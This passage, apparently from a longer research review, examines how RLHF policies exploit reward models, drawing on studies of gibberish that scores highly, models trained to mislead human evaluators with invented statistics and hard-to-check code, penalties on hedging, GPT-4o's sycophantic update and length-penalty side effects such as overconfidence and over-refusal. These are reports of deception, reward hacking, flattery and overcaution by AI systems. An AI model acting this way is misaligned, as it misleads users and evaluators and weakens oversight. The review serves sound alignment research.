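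This is direct evidence about whether a new extreme appears when someone forbids the old one. The search still found flaws after the first round of retraining, but not after the second. Yudkowsky's hypothesis predicts the first result better than the second. But the search was the same each time, and it can't find a flaw that both of its reward models share, so a different search might still succeed. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* leaves retraining on its own strings to future work, so we don't know whether that would stop them from scoring highly or only lead the search to new ones.

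### The dispute over squiggles

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped develop learning from human comparisons, disagreed in 2018 about whether anyone could remove such flaws. Zack M. Davis's *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) quotes both sides. They were discussing adversarial examples, inputs that look ordinary to people but that a neural network gets badly wrong. An attacker can make one from a photograph by making the tiny change to each pixel that would most increase the network's error.

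Yudkowsky expected gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever a network learned, so that special inputs from outside the training data would be labeled differently from how people intended. He thought that by the time people were trying to build human-level AI with machine learning, no competitive version of gradient descent would avoid squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find. He also thought that no amount of computing power the universe could supply would remove them.

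Christiano replied that a network probably needs more capacity, and therefore more data, to classify every slightly altered image correctly than to get most of them right. He thought adversarial training would probably work with enough of both, and asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite. Adversarial training means training the network on the attacker's examples with the correct labels, much as Bukharin and colleagues later did.

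Davis saw some reason for optimism in experiments on images. Aleksander Madry and colleagues had trained a network on attacked images of handwritten digits. An attacker could then change the network's answer only by altering an image in ways that people would also notice, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 to turn it into a 4. Guy Gaziv and colleagues attacked networks trained in a similar way and found that the alterations also changed what people saw in the pictures, while random changes of the same size did not. After adversarial training, the networks' categories seemed closer to ours.

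Davis presented this as a clue and acknowledged that Madry's networks were still vulnerable to other attacks. Davis also warned that a function which is right about almost all natural inputs isn't safe to use as the target of an enormous search for unnatural ones.

A commenter on the essay objected that adversarial training only treats symptoms. Adversarial training requires a description of what the attacker may do and a correct label for every example. Researchers can assume that a slightly altered image keeps its label, but there is no similar rule for an AI that can change anything in the world, or for text, where adding the word "not" can make a right answer wrong.

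The gibberish study supports Yudkowsky's prediction that the flaws would exist. Eight years later, a leading reward model still had them. Finding them didn't require a powerful intelligence, since language models with about 8 billion parameters did it using only the scores. Yudkowsky also predicted that no competitive method would remove the flaws, but the study didn't test a reward model trained on such strings. The strings are also cruder than adversarial images, because they don't look ordinary and a simple check for fluent language might catch them.

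The results for Christiano's view are mixed but somewhat favorable. Size alone is not enough, since Bukharin and colleagues' search succeeded against a model with 340 billion parameters. But Christiano was talking about size and data combined with adversarial training, and the search stopped working when the researchers added adversarial training. That result matches what he expected, though the adversarial training test was small, with one kind of search and fairly small reward models.

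Davis's optimism is harder to assess because it rests on images. The altered pictures that fooled the best networks also influenced people, but the gibberish that fooled the reward models would influence nobody. These reward models had not come similarly close to human judgment, regardless of how they ranked on a benchmark. However, the commenter's worry about labels hardly applies to gibberish. Anyone can see that a string of code fragments is a bad story about a dog, so labeling such strings correctly would take almost no effort.

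### Fitting error or faulty goal

A more basic objection is that these strings aren't edge instantiation at all. In the cauldron example, the designer's mistake was to choose a utility function that assigns more utility to 4,000 buckets than to four, and an agent that represented this function more accurately would still flood the room. The gibberish scores highly because the network failed to learn what the raters wanted, not because the designer chose the wrong goal. No rater approved of anything like it, and a network that predicted the raters better would give it a low score.

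But Yudkowsky's definition also covers taught goals, and nobody labeled a molecular face as a smile either. If fitting errors don't count as edge instantiation, neither does Hibbard's smile recognizer, which is the hypothesis's best-known example. The optimizer also has no access to the goal the raters had in mind. In the gibberish study, the search received only the reward model's scores, and those scores were the goal it was given.

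I think this reply is right about the definition. But anyone who understood the goal in the smile example could have predicted that the smiles would shrink, while nobody could have predicted "Enumeration" and "Concat". The two searches of the same reward model also ended with average scores 10 points apart.

Russell's point about neglected variables doesn't fit the gibberish well either, because the low scores for random tokens show that the reward model did distinguish sense from nonsense. The strings look like exceptions to a rule it had mostly learned. The summaries from 2020 are closer to the smile example, because a reward model that overrates requests for advice rewards the policy for overdoing them.

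A better fit is also harder to get than the objection implies. By the usual test, accuracy on ordinary answers, the Skywork model already had the best fit on its benchmark. Davis describes a much simpler case, in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two spheres, one inside the other. The network made no mistakes on 10 million random points, but the boundary it had learned was wrong in most directions, so it would still misclassify some points. Training on more comparisons between ordinary answers might likewise do little to stop nonsense strings from scoring highly.

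Another possible remedy is a reward model that scores unfamiliar text conservatively, like the ideal proxy in Aouad and colleagues' theory. Real reward models don't do this, but disagreement between them can be a warning. Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models that differed only in their random seeds. Among the responses their search found, quality tended to be lower where the two models disagreed more (a correlation of −0.70). Among ordinary responses the correlation was only −0.05, so a penalty for disagreement would mostly add noise there.

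The Qwen grader's perfect score for "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step" is different because it may not be a fitting error. The grader had learned to find wrong steps, and the sentence doesn't contain one, so a more accurate detector of wrong steps could give it the same score. The score didn't measure progress towards an answer, and the policy reduced that progress to zero. Russell's remark predicts this, and it happened in ordinary reinforcement learning, without a search designed to find flaws. Although the sentence is good English, it fits Yudkowsky's hypothesis better than the gibberish does. Better training data for the same task wouldn't fix the problem. The developers would have to change what they reward, for example by also checking the final answer, as Tiwari and colleagues recommend.

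## Confident falsehoods and answers that please

The gibberish exploited the model gap. A policy can also exploit the rater gap, by producing things that people approve of but shouldn't.

### A robot hand in front of a ball

The best-known example is a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping to the people judging it. OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* describes this case. The post is about *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on non-experts' choices between pairs of short clips. These people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did.

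OpenAI solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues. The fix was easy because the developers could tell that the hand held nothing and could work out what the evaluators were failing to see. With a long document or a complicated program, developers may be no better able than the evaluators to spot errors.

### Wrong answers that persuade

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether language models learn a similar trick through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They chose two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, then picked one and argued for it. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the dataset's tests, about 34 per problem.

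For the reading task, they trained one policy against a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They trained another against one based on people's judgments of arguments like those in the task. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the students in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

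The researchers then recruited 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, through a freelancing site and gave them three minutes to judge each answer. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before or after training.

| | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
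|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before → after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before → after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares two wrong outputs for the same question. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than a coin toss. They weren't putting in less effort, since they used the full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

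Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often irrelevant or inconsistent, and one started in favor of one option and ended in favor of the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. It supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up economic statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The trained model's incorrect programs were harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests, and some of the programs passed all of those tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the dataset's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program, but the students found the fault more easily in the original model's program.

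The researchers also trained policies on correctness itself. Those policies became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the mistakes persuasive.

It is less clear how much of the effect comes from the rater gap. The task-specific reward model learned from people who had no time limit, while the evaluators had three minutes for a passage that takes perhaps fifteen to read. Some arguments may have exploited an error in the reward model and also happened to fool people in a hurry. Still, many people who rate chatbots also spend only about a minute on each answer. The programming reward, by contrast, was not a learned model. The models had 7 billion parameters and are now several generations old, so the results show that ordinary training could have this effect in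 2024, but not how often it happens in current assistants.

### The penalty for doubt

An answer can also please people by sounding sure. Fein and colleagues tested how reward models score hedged answers by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before answers to questions in mathematics and other subjects. A reward model that can distinguish correct answers from wrong ones on a task should rank an unhedged correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer, and an unhedged wrong answer.

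This order rewards honesty about uncertainty. Suppose the four kinds of answer score 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the policy is right with probability p. A blunt answer scores 3p on average, and a hedged one scores 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. The blunt answer scores higher only if p is above one half, so a policy that is probably wrong does better to admit doubt. But if hedging lowers the score by the same amount whether the answer is right or wrong, the blunt answer scores higher at every value of p, even when the policy is guessing.

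The five reward models were much closer to this constant penalty. In 19 of the 20 combinations of reward model and question set, the model usually scored blunt wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. The exception was the AllenAI model on a set of factual questions, where it favored the hedged version 62.6% of the time. On the mathematics questions, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored the hedged version higher only 0.7% of the time.

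The penalty also lowered the scores of correct answers below those of wrong ones. When the correct answer expressed doubt, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for the old DeBERTa model, which started with lower accuracy, to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. On mathematics, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B preferred a hedged correct answer to an unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

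On MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, the same Skywork model scored the blunt version of the correct answer above the hedged version almost as often when it hadn't identified that answer (98.6% of cases) as when it had (99.7%). A penalty for doubt could be reasonable when the model has identified the correct answer, but the penalty wasn't limited to those cases. When Fein and colleagues removed the direction associated with hedging from the models' activations, the average penalty shrank to less than 4 points in every model.

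Human raters didn't judge the same pairs, so we can't tell whether the reward models learned this preference from people or exaggerated a weaker human one. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people approve flawed answers that sound assertive, so the raters are a plausible source.

Agreement with the user was harder to correct. Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to the user's message, using only questions that the reward model got right without one. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models still favored it between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a direction from the activations reduced this, but always with drawbacks, such as less agreement with users who were right. This makes sense because agreeing is often correct, and a reward model can't detect when it isn't without identifying the right answer.

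### GPT-4o in April 2025

Approval misled OpenAI when it updated ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

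OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

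Suppose, for example, that a flattering reply scores 1 point less than an honest one on the primary signal and 2 points more on user ratings. If user ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering reply's total score differs from the honest one's by 2w − (1 − w), or 3w − 1, so it scores higher once w exceeds one third. The honest reply still scores higher after w rises from 0.25 to 0.30, so a developer who tests that change alone sees no problem. A second increase of the same size, to 0.35, makes the flattering reply score higher.

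Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations showed no problems, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday, April 27, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

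The user trial couldn't be an independent check, because it also measured whether people liked the answers. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback. Someone may enjoy one flattering reply but be worse off after a month of them, and a thumbs-up records only the enjoyment. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, test for sycophancy before each release, and let concerns about behavior stop a launch even when user trials look good. It has not published how much each change in the update contributed to the sycophancy, so the role of the thumbs-up signal remains OpenAI's best guess.

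### Failures that nobody notices

In Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, the pessimist Doomimir argues that raters will make mistakes when they reward what looks good to them, and that training will then favor a policy that models the rating process over one that adopts the intended goal. The optimist Simplicia replies that neural networks cope well with bad labels. A network can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is slightly more common than any particular wrong one. Simplicia asks why biased ratings would do more than slightly reduce performance.

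The answer depends on whether raters make the same mistakes. Random mistakes cancel out, but if most raters make the same one, the wrong label becomes the most common and the network learns it. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, evaluators approved fewer than half of the wrong answers before the model's training and about two thirds afterwards. On a typical question, a majority vote would therefore have gone from rejecting the wrong answer to accepting it, so hiring more evaluators would not have helped.

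In the discussion below the dialogue, Davis, still writing as Simplicia, cited Stiennon and colleagues' summaries, which labelers liked less and less as optimization continued. Davis found it hopeful that researchers could run such experiments while the models were still too weak to be dangerous. Davis also suspected that oddities such as "pls halp" would disappear with larger reward models.

A commenter replied in Doomimir's voice that the experiment had not measured the most important failures. People both supplied the training labels and judged the results, so the experiment could not reveal faults that people overlook. Developers soon notice a policy that writes "pls halp" and can fix it. But a policy would also learn to satisfy raters who share a false belief, reward detailed citations they have no time to check, or favor advice that works at first and does harm decades later, as leaded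 petrol did. Its ratings would rise, and nobody would know it needed fixing.

The KL penalty also does less to prevent such failures. If the reference policy writes a fluent argument for the wrong answer once in twenty tries, always writing one adds log 20, or about 3 nats, of KL divergence. The high-scoring token sequence that Kwa and colleagues found would add about 1,340 nats. A penalty that prevents gibberish may therefore do almost nothing to prevent persuasive mistakes. Davis expected some sycophancy for similar reasons, but found it much less frightening than a model that threatened or bribed its raters, which would be a large departure from the reference policy. The commenter thought that tricks would simply work better, since a language model can't carry out a threat or pay a bribe.

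Davis and the commenter were closer on whether researchers can study hidden failures. The commenter agreed that they can, if they judge the results by a better standard than the one that produced the training labels. Wen and colleagues did this by comparing the verdicts of people in a hurry with an answer key from people with unlimited time. Without the key, they would have seen approval rise by 6 to 14 points and concluded that the models had improved. Their study supports both Davis's claim that experiments can reveal such failures and the commenter's warning that ordinary ratings would miss them.

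This method needs a task with a known answer, so it can't be used on advice whose effects take decades. One alternative is to look for signs of deception inside the network. Wen and colleagues tried this with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but their probe did little better than chance on the policy they studied.

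GPT-4o is a partial counterexample to the commenter's claim, because testers sensed a problem before the release and OpenAI confirmed it within days. But we only hear about failures that someone noticed, so we can't infer from this case how many others remain undetected.

### The maximum of approval

If *an unnatural result* has to look strange, these exploits don't qualify. A fabricated statistic looks like a real one, and the robot hand fooled people because it looked like a hand grasping a ball. The exploits meet this criterion only if they are judged by someone who has checked the statistic or seen the robot from the other side.

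In another respect, persuasive falsehoods are closer to Yudkowsky's hypothesis than the gibberish is. The gibberish scores near one reward model's maximum, but real raters would put it near the bottom. A persuasive falsehood can score well with both. If developers made their reward models perfect predictors of approval, the gibberish would lose its high score, but the falsehoods would keep theirs. This resembles the version of the smile example in which the recognizer makes no mistakes and the machine wires human faces into permanent smiles, because the machine satisfies exactly the goal its makers taught it, but that goal is wrong.

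The most highly approved answer may still be honest if the policy knows the truth and the raters can recognize it. A falsehood has the advantage when the truth is hard to find, hard to check or unwelcome. Researchers have searched for high-scoring gibberish, but nobody has searched the same way for the answers that people approve of most, so we don't know what those answers are.

Confidence is the best candidate for *an extreme value*. If a score always penalizes expressions of doubt, the highest-scoring policy never expresses any, however unreliable its answers are. But Fein and colleagues measured only the reward models and didn't train a policy to see whether it would stop expressing doubt. The robot's hand, by contrast, was in an ordinary position, and OpenAI published no figures for GPT-4o's flattery.

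There is almost no evidence on whether a new extreme appears when someone forbids the old one. OpenAI mentions no new trick after it added the white lines, and it withdrew the GPT-4o update instead of penalizing flattery and continuing to train.

We also don't know whether these exploits worsen with stronger search. Wen and colleagues compared models before and after training and found that optimization made wrong answers more persuasive, but the comparison doesn't show whether further optimization would add to the effect. A more capable policy would find the right answer more often, but would also argue better for a wrong one. To see which effect is larger, researchers could repeat the experiment with policies of different sizes and training lengths, and count how many wrong answers evaluators approve in total.

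## What happens when one exploit is penalized

Yudkowsky's hypothesis predicts that when developers forbid one extreme, the optimizer will settle on another. In the heroin example from *Nearest unblocked strategy*, the AI turns to cocaine once its programmers penalize heroin. As they add penalties, it considers inventing a drug that isn't on their list, advertising heroin, and paying people to administer it. The penalties seem to work until the AI becomes able to think of a new strategy.

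Developers subtract a length penalty from a reward model's score, though only to correct a fairly mild bias. In a comment on the article, Paul Christiano doubted that anyone would build a system that maximizes something minus an improvised penalty, because the approach "looks totally doomed". The length penalty has this form, and an experiment has now examined what else changes when it is used.

### A penalty on length

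In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Max Lamparth, Daniel Fein and three colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on a public set of instructions. They used GRPO and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model from the length and gibberish experiments. Each answer earned

reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100),

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. At λ = 8, every 100 tokens cost 8 points. The researchers trained four policies at each setting, with different random seeds, for 600 steps each.

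Each policy then answered 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA in its own words and gave the probability that each answer was right. Another language model checked the answers. Each policy also answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The last row of the table is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer came with higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

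| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Confidence separates right from wrong | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

Training without the length penalty left confidence and accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the deterioration. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty had worked. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, because optimization pressure moved from length to expressed confidence.

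Some of the damage may simply come from penalizing length too hard. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the gap between confidence and TriviaQA accuracy widened by 19 points, from 24 to 43, but falling accuracy accounts for 15 of those points and rising confidence for only 4. The researchers did not test whether the reward model's tendency to reward confidence caused that 4-point rise.

The strongest penalty, λ = 8, was harsh. It takes 16 points from a 200-token answer, and in the gibberish study this reward model scored GPT-5's answers about 21 points above random tokens. Ordinary training had added only 12 tokens to the average answer, and λ = 4 was enough to remove them. At λ = 4, the side effects were too small to establish with four runs. Even at λ = 8, the size of the drop in TriviaQA accuracy is uncertain, as the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from 29% to 52%.

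An earlier experiment by Miao and colleagues had a similar result. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with a length penalty, and the policies still got worse late in training, now by being too cautious and refusing requests. But they showed this through examples and didn't count refusals without the penalty, so the refusals may have occurred without it too.

### Why the pressure moves

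Suppose a reward model gives one point for each standard deviation of length and one for each standard deviation of confidence. In the reference policy's answers, both features are normally distributed, with a correlation of −0.5. Longer answers are less confident because they tend to contain more qualifications.

With β = 1, the best policy raises average length and average confidence by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 standard deviations each, relative to the reference policy. The 0.5 is subtracted because rewarding either feature tends to lower the other. If the developer removes length from the score, average confidence rises to 1 standard deviation above the reference policy's, and average length falls to 0.5 below. Confidence rises because dropping a qualification no longer lowers the score by shortening the response. The KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.5 nats both before and after the repair,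 so optimization moves the policy equally far, but in a different direction.

The result depends on the sign of the correlation between length and confidence in the policy's own writing. If longer answers were more confident (a correlation of +0.5), removing length from the score would lower average confidence from 1.5 standard deviations above the reference to 1. With no correlation, confidence would stay the same. Penalizing one exploit therefore encourages another only when the two are negatively correlated.

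The evidence is mixed on whether a length penalty increases flattery. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit users who had asked whether they were in the wrong, and whom other users had blamed. Responses that endorsed the user's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, so a length penalty might encourage flattery. However, Beigi and colleagues found that training a policy to exploit either length or flattery also increased the other, so penalising one might reduce both. In the training runs with a length penalty, the policies did not become significantly more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected.

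Optimization pressure can move to many other features. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit of the same Skywork reward model that tested 17 suspicious features while holding length fixed. The reward model rewarded ten of them, although a stronger language model rated them unfavourably. These included triple spaces between words and a made-up quotation from a named official.

### What a fixed test can't show

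Developers usually check a repaired reward model on a fixed set of responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score computed from such a set can always show whether the repair removed a bias, moved it to another feature or overcorrected it. This holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every response in the set.

The proof constructs four cases that differ only in the reference policy. The reward model, the repair and the test responses are the same, so every possible test gives the same result in all four. Discouraging length improves quality in the cases where the policy's longer answers tend to be worse, and reduces it where they tend to be better. The longer answers may also have more of a second feature, in which case discouraging length reduces that feature too. Whether the repair works depends on these correlations in the policy's answers, which the tests can't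 detect because the test responses don't come from the policy.

The paper defines substitution more broadly than the nearest unblocked strategy. Any change in another irrelevant feature counts, as long as true quality doesn't improve, so substitution doesn't always mean that a new exploit has appeared. In the proof's example of harmful substitution, the second feature becomes less common. The theorem still holds, because reversing the sign of one correlation would make that feature more common instead.

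Fixed tests can still predict a good deal despite the theorem, though they guarantee nothing. In an experiment the paper cites, researchers trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of noise. The models' accuracy on a standard benchmark had a correlation of 0.75 with how well best-of-n selection worked, and 0.61 with how well reinforcement learning worked.

To tell whether the repair worked or the policy switched to another exploit, a developer has to optimize one policy against the original reward model and another against the repaired one, then compare their outputs. If true quality rises and no other suspect feature changes, the repair succeeded. This comparison requires a list of features to watch and a measure of true quality, which developers lacked in the first place. It can rule out only new exploits that involve the listed features.

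One published repair for length bias estimates a reward model's average score at each answer length and subtracts it. Over answers to many different prompts, this reduced the correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04, averaged across five reward models. But best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Three reward models that had favoured longer answers now favoured shorter ones. The repair also hardly affected the quality of the chosen answers. When each reward model chose the best of 64 answers, the repaired versions won between 48.2% and 51.2% of length-adjusted comparisons with the originals.

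Fein and Lamparth's earlier method, which removes a direction from the reward model's activations, worked better. It won 51.5% to 54.4% of comparisons with four of the reward models, but only 46.2% with the AllenAI model. That model already gave slightly lower scores to longer answers to the same prompt, so it had little bias towards length for the method to remove.

### Thirty published repairs

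Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published repairs. Five made the policy worse in at least one setting, although in two of these cases the harm showed up only in the new best-of-64 tests. Twelve improved the policy, but the studies did not report enough about other features to rule out substitution. For the remaining thirteen, the studies either did not measure the effect on the policy's quality or did not separate it from other changes. None of the studies measured how confident the repaired policy had become.

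These figures show a lack of evidence more than a record of failure, and some of the repairs look good. Liu and colleagues added training examples that paired prompts with responses to other prompts, which discourages a reward model from scoring features unrelated to the prompt. The policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, and its answers became shorter. Because this approach doesn't target a particular feature, it leaves fewer obvious features for the policy to exploit instead. Group relative reward rescaling also shortened answers without lowering win rates.

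In another surveyed study, Shen and colleagues found that human judges preferred the repaired policy about 57% of the time, so any bias that replaced the padding apparently bothered them less. But human approval is a poor test for the substitution that Lamparth's team found, since people may prefer an answer precisely because it hides uncertainty.

When researchers have measured something other than the penalized exploit, the changes are often small. Srivastava and colleagues found that a policy selected with their repaired reward model refused harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often than one selected with the original. A commenter on *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* argues that people who patch current systems understand them well enough to make a patch fairly general, as OpenAI did when its instruction about goblins also covered other animals.

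### Averaging several reward models

A developer who doesn't know which exploit comes next could train several reward models and combine their scores, in the hope that an exploit that works on one won't work on the rest. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a larger reward model in place of human raters and found that it helped. Cautious ways of combining the scores, such as using the lowest one, worked best, while a plain average brought limited gains.

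*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human comparisons instead and reported less encouraging results. A language model acting as judge preferred the policies selected by ensembles, but several real exploits remained, including longer summaries, because every member of the ensemble rewarded them.

Suppose five reward models each overrate padding by one point and make independent errors with a standard deviation of one point. Averaging them reduces the independent error to 1/√5, or about 0.45 points, but padding still gets an extra point. Using the lowest of the five scores instead makes scores lower overall, but padding keeps the same advantage. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that an ensemble whose members start from the same pretrained network reflects only the uncertainty from having a limited number of comparisons. It can't reveal a mistake that comes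 from the shared network.

Later work has mostly reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists ensembles whose members share one network and differ only in their final layers or in small added components, and others that average the networks' parameters into a single model. These methods don't address errors that the members share, and sharing more of the network may well make such errors more common.

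In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy learned from the judgments of several language models instead of trained reward models. Its reward rose more smoothly than with one judge. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved at first but fell with longer training while the combined reward kept rising. The policy seems to have found strategies that all the judges rewarded.

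### Retraining on the policy's new answers

A length penalty discourages only long answers. New comparisons between the policy's latest answers can teach it what else raters dislike, because raters can object to anything they notice, whether or not the developers thought of it. These comparisons also train the reward model on the kind of text it is now scoring.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* estimated the benefit in advance. Its formula for one round of reinforcement learning gives a gain of d × (a − b × log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose that the developer covers the same distance in k rounds of d/k each, and that each new reward model is as good near its starting point as the first one was. The total gain is then

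d × (a − b × log d + b × log k).

Retraining therefore adds b × d × log k, so each doubling of the number of rounds helps by the same amount. Retraining doesn't affect the term with a, which includes the loss from ordinary noise in the scores. The paper warns that the formula must fail beyond some number of rounds.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the procedure for four rounds, mostly with eight random seeds per method. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human raters. In each round, the policy, which had 410 million parameters, answered 1,000 prompts. The reward model compared the answers, and the researchers trained a new proxy with 70 million parameters on the results.

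Overoptimization shrank from round to round. In the first round, the true score became negative once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from the reference policy. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that distance. But the improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and a small gap between the proxy score and the true score remained with every method tested.

Keeping all the old comparisons and adding the new ones worked best. Training only on the newest comparisons was worse. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds was also worse, and did no better than using the latest model. With proxies of 160 million parameters, though, combining the models worked almost as well as keeping all the data.

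The policy's starting point also mattered, and resetting it to the reference policy before each round was safest. When the researchers continued from the last trained policy, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average true score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Better reward models could not reverse this, partly because the policy had lost much of its variety and had few alternatives left to try. Developers can repeat the cycle, but they may have to discard the exploited policy each time.

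### Does repeated repair converge?

It came close in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. Adversarial retraining against nonsense also defeated its search after two rounds. Neither result would have occurred if each exploit had been replaced by an equally bad one. But both experiments had reliable labels, because the first treated its large reward model as correct by definition and the second dealt with nonsense, which people easily recognize. Retraining would not reduce the rater gap where raters approve of persuasive falsehoods.

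Repairs to single features have a weaker record, and nobody has run a long series of them while measuring what each one displaced. Lamparth and colleagues worry that every unchecked repair introduces a new bias into the next round. In their experiment, overconfidence replaced padding. The policy's average stated confidence was 84% although it was right only 41% of the time, but that confidence was just three points above where the model began, so it was not a new extreme. Overconfidence is also less similar to padding than cocaine is to heroin. The experiment supports the claim that optimization pressure shifts when a penalty blocks one exploit, but gives less support to the claim that it shifts to another extreme of the same kind.

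Yudkowsky calls edge instantiation "resistant", meaning that many attractive solutions fail, but he denies that it is ultimately unsolvable. GreaterWrong's *patch resistant* defines the term in the same way, as a warning that simple fixes will make the problem reappear elsewhere. Yudkowsky thinks one solution that might work is an agent whose goal covers everything people care about, so that no variable is neglected and pushed to an extreme. Retraining on the policy's own answers is a small step in that direction, because each round adds things the earlier scores missed. A length penalty addresses only length, so it is closer to the 50-kilogram rule.

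The hypothesis is also about advanced agents, and it predicts that early failures will look easy to patch. Both sides would therefore predict success with a policy of 410 million parameters. They disagree about what happens when the search becomes stronger than the one the repair was designed for. Wolf and colleagues provide some evidence on this by comparing the distributions of proxy and true scores as well as their averages. In every round, the two distributions first grew more alike and then drifted apart as the policy moved beyond the kind of answers in the latest training data. Later repairs slowed this drift, but none stopped it.

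## Where the comparison breaks down

In Yudkowsky's cauldron example, the agent compares its options and floods the workplace because flooding scores highest. A language model may pad its answers without ever evaluating their scores. Training made padding more probable, and after release the model usually runs without the reward model. Reward model exploits also differ from Yudkowsky's examples in where the policy starts, what the score covers and how easily people can undo the damage.

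### Reward as reinforcement

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce agents that pursue reward. The essay is about policy-gradient methods, which make an action more probable if it led to reward. GRPO, the algorithm used in several of the experiments on length, is a policy-gradient method.

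Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognizing rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later learn what the button does. Pressing the button itself would make the robot more likely to press it again, but its training has given it no reason to want that. Turner concludes that reward builds habits into an agent and shouldn't be taken to describe what the agent values.

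Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will eventually find the policy with the most reward. Turner objects that, if the theorems' conditions held for people, anyone would end up crossing the world to take cocaine, provided it was rewarding enough. The conditions fail because real agents don't try everything. Turner also rejects the argument that, because training selects for high reward, it must produce reward-seekers. Training selects equally for whatever accompanies reward. If the goal is always the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, but people mostly want other things.

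If Turner is right, whatever a reward model would score highest matters less, because no agent is looking for it. Turner advises researchers to stop worrying about finding objectives that are safe to maximize.

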